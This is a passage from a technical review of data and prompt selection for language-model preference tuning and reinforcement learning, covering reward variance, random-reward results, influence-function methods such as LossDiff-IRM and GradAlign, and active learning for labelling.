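There is also a theoretical reason to favour hard prompts, although Bae and colleagues draw a different conclusion from it. They use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how far the starting model is from the best possible one on a prompt. They state that this divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β again scales the penalty for drift. That bound is wrong, because with β = 0.1 and p = 0.5 it gives a minimum of 12.5, while their exact formula gives 4.3.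 With the same β, the exact value is 6.7 at a success rate of 10% and 0.9 at 90%, so by this measure a hard prompt leaves much more room for improvement than an easy one with the same success variance.

A prompt that the model never solves gives no signal under a right-or-wrong reward, but a different reward can provide one. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) broke difficult problems into sub-questions and gave partial credit for each one the model answered correctly before its first mistake. Responses that all end in the wrong answer can then earn different rewards. For example, a response that correctly answers two of four sub-questions gets 0.25, and one that answers none gets 0.

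This raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over four benchmarks to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO with the ordinary reward. The sub-questions also guide the model towards a solution during training, so reward variance may not account for the whole gain.

Results from training on a single problem challenge ranking by variance more directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) ranks problems by how much the model's accuracy on them varied over an earlier training run, which differs from success variance. Training on a single problem from the top, middle or bottom of this ranking nearly always improved performance on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by at least 30%. The exceptions were problems on which the model struggled to earn any reward, so earning some reward mattered much more than a high rank. But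 for some of these problems, the gain may have come mainly from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, which almost any solvable problem can teach.

### Large updates that do not transfer

High reward variance on a training prompt does not guarantee progress on other prompts. In the homework example, the model might include the shop's catalogue code in half of its product descriptions, which would give that prompt the highest possible success variance, but no school question depends on the code. The next section covers methods that compare the direction of an update with the direction that would improve performance on a validation set.

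The same problem can arise when the training and test questions are similar. In the GSM8K runs of Foster and colleagues, training accuracy approached 95%, while test accuracy stayed below 60%. LILO raised training accuracy faster but did not change the ratio between training and test accuracy. Foster and colleagues also tried LILO on Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Many questions still had high success variance, but training on them barely improved the model. Possible reasons include overfitting, a lack of capacity and forgetting old questions while learning new ones.

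### Rewards decided by coin toss

Suppose that an answer checker ignores the response and tosses a fair coin. Every prompt then has a success rate of 50% and the maximum success variance of 0.25. But the rewarded and unrewarded responses differ only by chance, so g₁ and g₀ are equal and the expected gradient is zero. A prompt that asks the model to guess the result of a coin toss causes the same problem even with a perfect checker, as Foster and colleagues point out. (A later section covers checkers that are only sometimes wrong.)

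Leng and colleagues prove that higher reward variance guarantees more progress per step, assuming that the squared gradient is at least a constant times the variance. A reward decided by a coin toss breaks this assumption, because its variance is high and its gradient is zero.

Training on random rewards has sometimes raised test scores by a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate over these results. In the best-known case, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

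The review lists three competing explanations:

- Clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can change a response's probability, may favour responses that the model already tends to give.
- Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
- Stronger models may gain for reasons unrelated to either clipping or memorised problems.

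*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports the second explanation. When the same Qwen model was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random ones brought at most small, unstable gains. Memorisation is unlikely to explain every case, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of one version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even with random tokens in place of the training questions. The large gain required an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning.

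Rewards set by a coin toss therefore can't teach a model which answers are right, but training on them can sometimes strengthen useful habits the model already has. This could also explain better scores after training on high-variance prompts. Developers can check by repeating the run on the same prompts with random rewards.

### From checkable answers to learned preferences

Nearly all the prompt-selection experiments above used tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. Preference tuning often relies on a learned reward model, which almost never gives two responses the same score, so dropping the prompts with zero variance would remove almost none of them. Variance also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward quadruples the variance.

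Errors in the reward model are a bigger problem, because they add to the variance. Suppose a pupil asks about photosynthesis and the model writes eight equally good explanations. The reward model gives four of them 0.52 and the other four 0.48 because of small differences in style. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, as if four answers had been right and four wrong. A right-or-wrong reward would have given all eight the same score, so they would have had no effect.

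*p1* (Zhaolin Gao, Yu Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates noise from real differences in a related problem, the search for a better system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model). Measured scores vary across system prompts partly because the model's answers are random and partly because some prompts are better. In tests on ten AIME problems, the search brought more improvement when the variance from real differences between prompts was larger. The method changes the instructions, not the model's parameters, so this finding is only indirect evidence for the same distinction in preference tuning.

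Razin and colleagues provide the best evidence on learned rewards. In a second experiment, they trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between language models. These results agree with the first experiment, in which variance and accuracy together predicted the gain in true reward better than either did alone.

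Developers can also raise variance artificially. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) push the rewards in each group towards the ends of the allowed range without changing their average or reversing their order. If four equally likely responses have rewards of 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. This makes the variance 29 times as large, but the third response, which was exactly average, now gets the same penalty as the worst one. Yang and colleagues report that training was much more efficient with this method than with ordinary GRPO. However, the method adds no information about which responses are better, and it can turn a small scoring error into a large difference in reward.

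Most of the support for using reward variance to choose prompts under a learned reward is still theoretical. Bae and colleagues show that if rewards follow a bell curve, the KL divergence between the starting model and the best one is proportional to reward variance. They treat the learned reward as the true goal, and their experiments cover only mathematics. Foster and colleagues note that variance needs more testing for rewards other than 0 and 1.

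Scoring the same responses with two reward models trained on different data could reduce the noise. If the models' errors are independent, the covariance between their scores (how much the scores rise and fall together) estimates the variance in quality alone. A bias that both models share, such as a preference for long answers, would still make a prompt look more informative than it is.

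## Do influence functions find the pairs that improve the model?

A large update can improve a model or harm it, depending on its direction. Influence functions take the direction into account by estimating how much the loss on a validation set would fall if one training example had slightly more weight. In the main experiment on preference pairs, a substitute for influence that takes less compute chose better training data than random selection or a reward model did, but the most useful pairs came from the middle of the influence ranking, not the top. In reinforcement learning, comparing update directions filtered out many prompts with random rewards, which selection by success variance tends to favour.

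### Giving one example slightly more weight

Let L(θ) be the average training loss of a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(θ; d) be its loss on one example d. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training ends at the lowest point of L, where the gradient of L is zero.
2. Giving d a small extra weight ε changes the loss to L(θ) + ε × ℓ(θ; d). The lowest point of this new loss is in a slightly different place, so the parameters move by a small amount Δθ.
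3. At the new lowest point, the two gradients cancel. The gradient of L has changed from zero to about H × Δθ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L. Therefore H × Δθ = −ε × ∇ℓ(d), which gives Δθ = −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(d).
4. This movement changes the validation loss by about ∇L_val · Δθ.

The fall in validation loss per unit of extra weight is therefore

influence of d = ∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

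Removing d from a set of N examples amounts to setting ε to −1/N, so it should raise the validation loss by about the influence divided by N.

The training gradient, ∇ℓ(d), describes the push that d gives the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns this push into a movement. The same push moves a parameter less where L curves steeply than where L is nearly flat, because steep curvature means that moving the parameter soon raises the loss on other examples. The validation gradient, ∇L_val, then shows whether the movement lowers the validation loss.

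A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. Zhang and colleagues use the common shortcut of replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Influence then becomes the dot product of the two gradients. One training step on d with learning rate η lowers the validation loss by about η times this dot product. The score therefore predicts the effect of the next step, but not of a whole training run that includes d.

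Suppose a model has only two parameters and the validation gradient is (2, 1). The table shows invented gradients for three pairs from the homework example at the first step of DPO.

| Pair | Training gradient | Norm | Influence (dot product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the shirt, correct label | (3, −4) | 5 | 2×3 + 1×(−4) = 2 |
| Price of the shirt, labels swapped | (−3, 4) | 5 | 2×(−3) + 1×4 = −2 |
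| Catalogue code | (−2.24, 4.47) | 5 | 0 |

The gradient norm doesn't distinguish these pairs, while influence ranks the correct pair first, the irrelevant one second and the mislabelled one last. The shortcut can also give the wrong sign. If L curves four times as steeply along the first parameter as along the second, the inverse Hessian divides the first coordinate by 4. The influence of the correct shirt pair is then 2×3/4 − 4 = −2.5, so giving it more weight would raise the validation loss.

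For DPO, write G for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's, and use the subscript i for validation pairs. The dot product becomes

influence = β² × σ(−m) × average over i of [σ(−mᵢ) × (Gᵢ · G)]

The sign of a pair's influence depends on whether the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the validation pairs. Validation pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight. The factor σ(−m) shrinks the influence of pairs the model has already learned, such as the "Paris" pair, even if they agree perfectly with the validation set.

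### Why the most influential pairs were not the best

Zhang and colleagues tested these scores on 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, with 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the 5,000 pairs for five epochs. After each epoch they computed every pair's influence, split the pairs into thirds and continued training on each third separately.

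As an earlier section described, only the middle third steadily lowered the test loss. The lowest third raised it and pushed the average margin on the test pairs below zero, so training on that third made the model worse. With the highest third, the test loss eventually rose even though the average margin kept growing. This can happen when a few test pairs gain a lot and most lose a little. Suppose ten test pairs each have a margin of 1, which gives an average loss of 0.31. If two of the margins rise to 12 and the other eight fall to 0, the average margin rises to 2.4 and the average loss rises to 0.55.

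Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest-influence pairs make the model overfit to the validation set. They attribute this to validation labels that imperfectly reflect real preferences, and show that errors in these labels add random noise to the influence scores. The noise is larger for pairs with large gradients, so the top of the ranking is less reliable. But this doesn't explain why pairs from the middle of the ranking are better than pairs from the top. If the errors are random, higher-scoring pairs should usually still be more helpful on average.

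Two other explanations are at least as plausible. High-influence pairs all push the model in a similar direction, so many steps on them can move it well beyond the small range where the estimate is valid. A dot product also grows with the length of the gradient, so both ends of the ranking contain pairs that cause large updates, while many pairs in the middle cause small ones, which are less likely to overfit. Ranking the pairs by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, would help separate the two explanations.

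Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with overlapping groups, each containing 60% of the pairs, and saw the same pattern. To use this result for data selection, they define the truncated influence function, which keeps the pairs whose influence lies between a lower and an upper percentile.

### A substitute that needs no gradients

Computing influence for these 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with the Llama model. Zhang and colleagues could not save time by using only a few layers, because influence was sometimes spread across all the layers. They instead used two scores that need only forward passes and together take about five minutes.

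The first score, LossDiff, is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. It has the same form as reducible loss. One step of size η along the validation gradient lowers the pair's loss by about η times the dot product of the pair's gradient and the validation gradient, so if the second model were one step from the current one, LossDiff would be about η times the influence. In practice, the second model is many steps away, which makes the approximation rougher. On Qwen, LossDiff had a rank correlation of 0.80 with influence.

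The second score is the implicit margin. On Llama, its rank correlation with influence was 0.66 early in training, but by the fifth epoch the ordinary correlation had dropped to 0.06. The DPO formula suggests why. Early on, pairs with negative margins often conflict with the rest of the data, and these conflicting pairs have negative influence. Later, once the model has memorised most of its training pairs, a large margin means an influence near zero.

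The combined method, LossDiff-IRM, works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the training pairs for a short period, such as one epoch, so that their losses and margins differ.
2. Train a second model on the validation pairs.
3. Compute LossDiff and the implicit margin for every training pair.
4. Keep the pairs that fall in the middle range of both scores, and train the model again on those pairs.

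The method therefore differs from both BeeS, which keeps the pairs with the largest margins, and Qi and colleagues' method, which keeps those with the smallest. After one epoch, about 77% of the pairs it selected matched those selected by truncated influence, compared with 67% to 70% for either score alone. Two random selections that each keep 60% of the data would already overlap by 60%, so only the amount above 60% indicates agreement beyond chance.

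Comparing the trained models is a better test of the substitute. On Pythia-410M, which is small enough for influence to be computed exactly, the substitute, LossDiff-IRM, produced a model about as good as truncated influence did. Pairs chosen by truncated influence gave a win rate of 86.2% on AlpacaEval, pairs chosen by LossDiff-IRM gave 85.2%, and the full dataset gave 73.5%.

### Results on a full preference dataset

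Zhang and colleagues then applied LossDiff-IRM to UltraFeedback, with 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent, against the same model before preference tuning. The share of pairs kept varied by model, from 52% to 64%, but was the same for all selection methods on a given model.

| Model | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 scores | Reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
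|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

LossDiff-IRM beat random selection by 7 to 12 points and the reward model by 2 to 6. Its lead over the reward model on Qwen is within sampling error, but it scored higher on all five models. Results were similar on three other benchmarks and with SLiC, an alternative to DPO. The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 13.58%, measured relative to the full-data win rate. For Llama, a relative gain of 11.4% is about 9 percentage points.

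LossDiff-IRM's lead over Huang and colleagues' alignment potential was less consistent. Alignment potential reached 80.9% with Llama, well below LossDiff-IRM, but 71.1% with Qwen, practically the same as LossDiff-IRM. RS-DPO, which builds new pairs from the model's own responses, beat both with Qwen, reaching 74.1%.

The pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped were clearly worse than those it kept. Llama's win rate was 61.2% after training on the dropped pairs, compared with 87.1% on the selected ones, and Qwen's was 58.3% compared with 71.5%. The dropped set's smaller size explains little of Llama's gap, because cutting the data to a random 64% lowered its win rate by only 2.5 points. Training on the dropped pairs still helped, since both models beat their untuned versions on this benchmark.

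Two features of the set-up favour LossDiff-IRM. It learns from 12,227 validation pairs that the full-data baseline never trains on, so a fairer baseline would train on all 61,135 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the percentile thresholds, trying the removal of 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% from each end of the two rankings. Performance with Llama rose and then fell as the thresholds became stricter. Their curves come from the same four benchmarks as the main results, so if they also used those benchmarks to choose the thresholds, the reported gains are somewhat too large. A developer with a new model or dataset would have to repeat the search, which takes several training runs.

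### Do different models need different pairs?

Both LossDiff and the implicit margin depend on the model, so LossDiff-IRM selects different pairs for different models. These selections overlap more within a model family than across families, which Zhang and colleagues use as part of their evidence that a pair's value depends on the model.

The results for GPT-4 scores, which are the same for every model, also give the claim some support. Selecting by these scores raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate by 2.7 points compared with training on the full dataset, but made no difference to Qwen's. On Vicuna-Bench it lowered Qwen's win rate from 62.1% to 52.2%, although that benchmark has only 80 questions.

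The overlap figures are weaker evidence, because scores are noisy and two training runs of the same model might also select different pairs. A more direct test is to train one model on the pairs selected for another. Gao and colleagues did this with their difficulty ranking, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved less with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own. This supports selecting pairs separately for each model, but it also shows that another model's ranking can still help.

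### Influence against margin when selecting ties

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) compare influence with a margin-based score in a setting where they know which features should matter. They start with models that have learned to favor irrelevant cues, such as emojis. To correct this, they add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the irrelevant cue. Each response in a tie is equally likely to be labeled "chosen", so the model learns to ignore the difference. They use each score to choose which ties to add when training on all of them would take too long.

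Here, influence measures how much a tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features, instead of its validation loss. For a simple model in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, Moya and colleagues derive

influence of a tie = (β / 2N) × tanh(m/2) × alignment

When the model already gives both responses the same reward, the margin m is 0, so tanh(m/2) is 0 and the tie teaches the model nothing. For large margins, tanh(m/2) approaches 1 or −1. The alignment term shows whether the tie's push reduces the reliance after the model's other weights have readjusted, so computing it requires the Hessian. If each tie is given a small weight, the influences of several ties add up, so choosing those with the highest influence is best to a first approximation.

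A forward pass gives only the margin, m. Moya and colleagues prove that if the irrelevant features of the ties follow a suitable bell-shaped distribution, the expected influence is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). This grows with the size of m, whatever its sign, so a developer who knows only the margins should pick the ties with the largest ones. In a tie the correct margin is 0, so any large margin is a mistake. The result doesn't carry over to ordinary preference pairs, where a large margin may be right.

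In the simple model, the predicted influence of each tie differed from the measured effect by about 4%, and the sign was right for 99.8% of ties. The effect was measured by refitting the model with each tie added, a direct check that is impractical for a large language model. The close match confirms that the theory works when its assumptions hold.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two artificial tasks. In one, the model chose between two hotels, and seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, usually pointed to the better one. In the other, the safer response was always the right choice and usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed these patterns. With 500 ties, selecting by margin instead of at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% on the hotel task and from 59.3% to 68.4% on the emoji task. Influence beat random selection on both tasks, but it only matched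 the margin on the hotel task and did worse than the margin on the emoji task, even though it requires gradients and an estimate of the Hessian. A developer who can build reliable ties may therefore not need influence to choose among them.

### Comparing gradients in reinforcement learning

The same idea applies to prompts in reinforcement learning. The training gradient is the policy gradient for one prompt, averaged over the model's sampled responses, and the validation gradient is the average policy gradient over a set of validation prompts. A prompt is useful if the two gradients point in similar directions.

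*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) recomputes both gradients at regular intervals during training. In the standard set-up, the model writes 16 responses to each of 5,120 candidate problems. GradAlign ranks the problems by the cosine similarity between each problem's gradient and the validation gradient, then trains the model on the top quarter, with 128 responses per problem. Yang and colleagues put the extra compute at about 65%, but their formula gives 52% with the settings they list.

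In their most informative experiment, they replaced the rewards for half the training problems with coin tosses. Random rewards are a weakness of success variance, as the previous section noted. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and used problems from a 2022 mathematics competition for validation. In the results table, "Similarity within the training set" refers to LearnAlign, a method that compares training gradients with each other and uses no validation set.

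| Selection rule | Random-reward problems selected at the start | At step 100 | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2 |
| Success rate closest to 50% | 82% | 87% | 15.2 |
| Similarity within the training set | 34% | 48% | 39.1 |
| GradAlign | 18% | 30% | 44.4 |

Choosing problems by success rate did far worse than random selection because problems rewarded by coin toss have a success rate of about 50%, which this method favours. GradAlign avoided most of these problems, since random rewards push the model in random directions. It still chose some, probably because a gradient estimated from 16 responses can match the validation gradient by chance. Ranking by cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than ranking by the dot product, which favours large gradients whatever their cause.

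GradAlign can also find relevant prompts in a mixed dataset. When only 12% of the training problems came from the target task, a number puzzle called Countdown, they made up 93% of its first selection. Test accuracy reached 34.0%, compared with 10.4% for random selection. The gain was smaller on a large collection of ordinary web questions, where neither flaw had been added deliberately. Average accuracy there was 47.1%, compared with 45.0%.

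The method has a theoretical limitation for preference tuning. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that this division preserves the expected direction of a prompt's gradient when rewards are 0 or 1, but they give a counterexample for continuous rewards, which learned reward models produce.

Most of the extra work in GradAlign is generating responses. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), generating a batch of responses with a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 320 seconds, while computing gradients and updating the model took 36. The paper's method, CROPI, therefore reuses responses that the starting model generated before training. It reweights them by how likely the current model is to generate them, and selects the best 10% of prompts for each phase of training.

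With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on all the data took 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI. Including the time for selection, CROPI was about 2.2 times as fast. Final accuracy improved only slightly. After 1,000 steps, CROPI averaged 70.3% on the two target benchmarks, compared with 69.4% for the full data and 69.1% for prompts selected once by success variance. Zhu and colleagues drew the validation prompts from the benchmarks' test sets, so these scores may be slightly inflated. On four other benchmarks that they didn't use for selection, the average rose from 27.1% to 29.6%.

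Rescoring seems to matter as much as the score itself. When Zhu and colleagues computed influence only once, the model ended with an average of 68.7% on the target benchmarks, lower than with the full data. Replacing influence with random selection in each phase also clearly lowered performance, so the benefit doesn't come just from changing the training set regularly.

The current model solved about 75% of CROPI's 100 highest-ranked prompts at the start of training and 87% later, so these were not the prompts with the greatest success variance. CROPI also can't score prompts that the starting model always solved or always failed, because their stored responses all have the same reward. A prompt that the starting model always failed therefore remains excluded even if it becomes learnable halfway through training.

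### Changing either gradient

A developer can also change the two gradients in the formula. *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the validation gradient for supervised fine-tuning. Each target example has a desired and an undesired response, and its weight is the model's length-adjusted probability for the desired response divided by the sum of the length-adjusted probabilities for both. Examples where the model already favours the desired response therefore count more.

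DPO does the opposite, since the factor σ(−mᵢ) gives more weight to validation pairs that the model gets wrong. Lin and colleagues prove that their weights are the best choice for increasing −log(1 − p), where p is the model's share for the desired response. This objective rewards an increase in p more when p is already high. If the aim were to increase log p instead, the weight would be 1 − p, and the examples the model gets wrong would count most. The proof therefore justifies the weights only for a developer who wants to increase −log(1 − p).

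Lin and colleagues used PRISM to select 5% of about 270,000 instructions. On multilingual question answering, PRISM beat LESS, an earlier influence method that uses equal weights, by 1.5 to 4.5 points across four models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it did worse than LESS with two of the four models. They also used PRISM to remove harmful training examples. In eight tests on one model, each run once, the weighting always improved the ranking of harmful examples, and the full method gave the lowest rate of dishonest answers in seven.

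*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) replaces the raw training gradient with the step the optimizer would take, and compares that step with the validation gradient. Developers rarely apply a raw gradient. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, divides each coordinate by its typical size during recent steps. This can reverse a ranking, just as curvature did in the two-parameter example, where dividing the first coordinate by 4 turned the helpful pair into a harmful one.

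Fan and colleagues tested this in pretraining by scoring twice as many texts as they trained on. With AdamW, selection lowered a 720-million-parameter model's loss on target tasks from 2.995 to 2.891. With Lion, which uses only the sign of each coordinate, selection didn't help (3.018 and 3.022), because the update barely depends on which text produced it. But the method requires computing a full gradient for every text, including those it rejects. When runs were compared after processing the same number of tokens, ordinary training did better with all five optimizers. Selection therefore reduced the number of training steps but not the total compute.

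### Are influence scores reliable in deep networks?

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point. Deep networks have many low points, and developers usually stop before reaching one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises three causes identified in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022):

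- Where a network ends up can depend more on its random starting weights than on the example in question.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant to its diagonal. This step, called damping, penalises large movements and so changes the quantity they are estimating.
- The formula assumes fully trained parameters, while developers often stop early to avoid overfitting.

The 2022 paper also replies that, with damping and a standard approximation of the Hessian called the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, influence describes a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is the result of adjusting the trained model to raise or lower the loss on d while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates this and stresses that influence is exact for this quantity.

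The reply shows that influence is well defined even when training has not converged, but it only partly answers the objection. A developer selecting data for a new run wants to know what happens after retraining, not after a small adjustment to a finished model, and the two effects may differ. In the retraining tests described earlier, influence methods reached rank correlations of only 0.36 to 0.46 on small language models.

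Influence functions have also done poorly in direct tests on fine-tuned models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested them on several tasks designed for the purpose and concluded that their earlier successes probably reflected the particular cases researchers had chosen. One suggested cause of the poor results is that it is unclear whether a fine-tuned model has converged. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) therefore proposes fine-tuning the model on an example and observing how its outputs change. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, so scale alone no longer prevents researchers from computing the scores, though the scores may still be inaccurate.

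The newer selection experiments suggest that influence can be useful even when individual scores are poor. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Pythia-410M, selecting pairs by truncated influence raised the win rate almost 13 points above training on the full data. GradAlign selected far fewer problems with random rewards than it would have by chance. Both results concern large groups of examples, where errors in individual scores partly cancel, so they don't show that the pair ranked 100th is better than the one ranked 200th. Even large groups can be misleading, as the overfitting in Zhang and colleagues' highest third shows.

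Compressing the gradients can introduce further errors. Zhu and colleagues save memory by projecting each gradient onto a much smaller number of random directions. When they projected whole gradients, only about 13% of each prompt's closest matches stayed the same, barely better than chance. When they discarded a random 90% of the coordinates before projecting, nearly 80% stayed the same. They suspect that the projection amplifies rounding errors. Before relying on compressed scores, a developer should check that they agree with the full ones.

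### What if the validation set is wrong?

Influence functions can only identify examples that help with what the validation set measures. The set can be small. With 10 validation problems instead of 100, GradAlign's accuracy on the Countdown task fell only from 34.0% to 32.7%. For reward models, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses 100 validation pairs. But Yang and colleagues warn that a set from the wrong domain would lead to selecting the wrong problems. They also found that training directly on the validation set gave higher accuracy on those problems than GradAlign but lower accuracy on other competitions, which is why a developer shouldn't simply do that instead.

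Random errors in the validation labels do limited damage. Zhang and colleagues swapped between 10% and 40% of the labels and repeated the selection. Performance fell as the errors increased, but in many cases stayed better than with the full dataset. They attribute this to the use of middling pairs, but averaging offers a simpler explanation. When a pair's margin is near 0, swapping its label almost exactly reverses its gradient. With 40% of the labels swapped, the average validation gradient shrinks to about a fifth of its length but keeps its direction, so the ranking of the training pairs stays roughly the same.

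Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. As with reducible loss, if the annotators of both the training and validation sets favour long answers, pairs that teach the model to write longer answers will score well. Zhang and colleagues took their validation pairs from UltraFeedback itself, so GPT-4 labelled both sets and any bias it has would affect the scores. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses this dependence to detect training pairs with a length bias, with a validation set in which the preferred answers are concise.

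## Does active learning beat choosing pairs at random?

When pairs have no labels, a developer has to decide which ones to pay annotators to label. Active learning chooses them with an acquisition function, a score computed from unlabelled pairs and the current model. Results in preference tuning are mixed. Rules based on uncertainty have often done no better than random selection when DPO trains directly on the labels. Rules that select for a large gap in quality did much better in one large comparison, but one baseline got a similar gain in DPO without any labels.

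Most methods work in rounds:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The acquisition function scores the resulting pairs.
3. Annotators label the pairs with the highest scores.
4. The developer trains the model on the labels and starts the next round, until the budget runs out.

The annotator could choose either answer, so the score has to account for both outcomes. If the model rates "Paris" above "Lyon" by a margin of 4, the loss will be 0.02 if the annotator agrees and 4.02 if not. Weighting these losses by the model's probabilities for the two outcomes, 98% and 2%, gives an expected loss of 0.09. A pair with a margin of 0 has an expected loss of 0.69, the highest possible. This expected loss is the entropy of the predicted label, and choosing the pairs with the highest entropy is called uncertainty sampling.

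### Which uncertainty can a label remove?

A model might give a pair a probability of 50% because it hasn't learned the relevant rule, as with the shirt problem, or because annotators would split evenly, as with the two good explanations of photosynthesis. The first kind of uncertainty is usually called epistemic and the second aleatoric. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) explains that active learning targets epistemic uncertainty because more data can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

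One model's probability can't separate the two, but the predictions of several models can. Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on different samples of the data. On the photosynthesis pair, all ten give 50%. On the shirt pair, five give 90% and five give 10%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the models disagree only on the shirt pair. Information gain measures this disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the photosynthesis pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the shirt pair. Active learning can then choose the pair with the highest information gain, which *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes as the pair whose label shares the most information with the reward model's parameters. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based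 Reward Learning* (2023) also considers a simpler rule, which chooses the pair on which the models' reward estimates disagree most.

Both rules miss errors that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

Isolating reducible uncertainty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *probly* (2026) compared active learning methods on ordinary classification tasks. On tabular data, most uncertainty methods did not beat random selection with the same base model. Scores that mixed both kinds of uncertainty did at least as well as scores for reducible uncertainty alone.

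### How much can a near-tie teach?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label is most uncertain when the two responses have nearly equal rewards. If p is the probability that the annotator picks the better response, one label carries p(1 − p) Fisher information about the reward gap. After n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). The last column of the table shows roughly how many labels it takes to reduce this error to half the gap, which is enough to be fairly sure which response is better.

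| True reward gap | Label agrees with the better response | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 10 |

A label on the near-tie gives more than twice as much information about the size of the gap as a label on the clearer pair. But finding out which response is better takes about 40 times as many labels for the near-tie, and choosing the worse one loses only 0.2 in reward instead of 2.

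How much a near-tie teaches depends on why the rewards are close. In the single-feature model from the section on margins, a label taught almost nothing near a margin of 0 because the responses barely differed in that feature. With several features, a near-tie can be more useful. If one response is more accurate and the other is clearer, a label shows how annotators trade accuracy against clarity, which a label on two almost identical responses can't show. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) therefore recommends comparisons with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide range of responses.

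Careless labelling removes much of a near-tie's advantage. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward gap by a number for the annotator's attention, and shows that the formula for the information in a label has the square of this number as a factor. By this formula, halving the attention cuts the information from a near-tie to a quarter, but only roughly halves it for a reward gap of 2.

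### Covering new directions

A reward model has many parameters, and a pair may reveal a lot about some of them and nothing about others. D-optimal design, a criterion from classical statistics, accounts for this. Each label adds p(1 − p) × zzᵀ to an information matrix, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. D-optimal design picks the pair that most increases the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true parameters probably lie.

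With two independent features, such as accuracy and length, the determinant is the product of the information about each. If earlier labels gave 8 units of information about length and 2 about accuracy, the product is 16. One more unit about length raises it to 18, and one more about accuracy raises it to 24, so the developer should label a pair that differs in accuracy.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, apply a similar idea to the language model itself. They let z be the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards. Swapping the labels only reverses the sign of z, so the score doesn't depend on the label:

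ActiveDPO score = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z)

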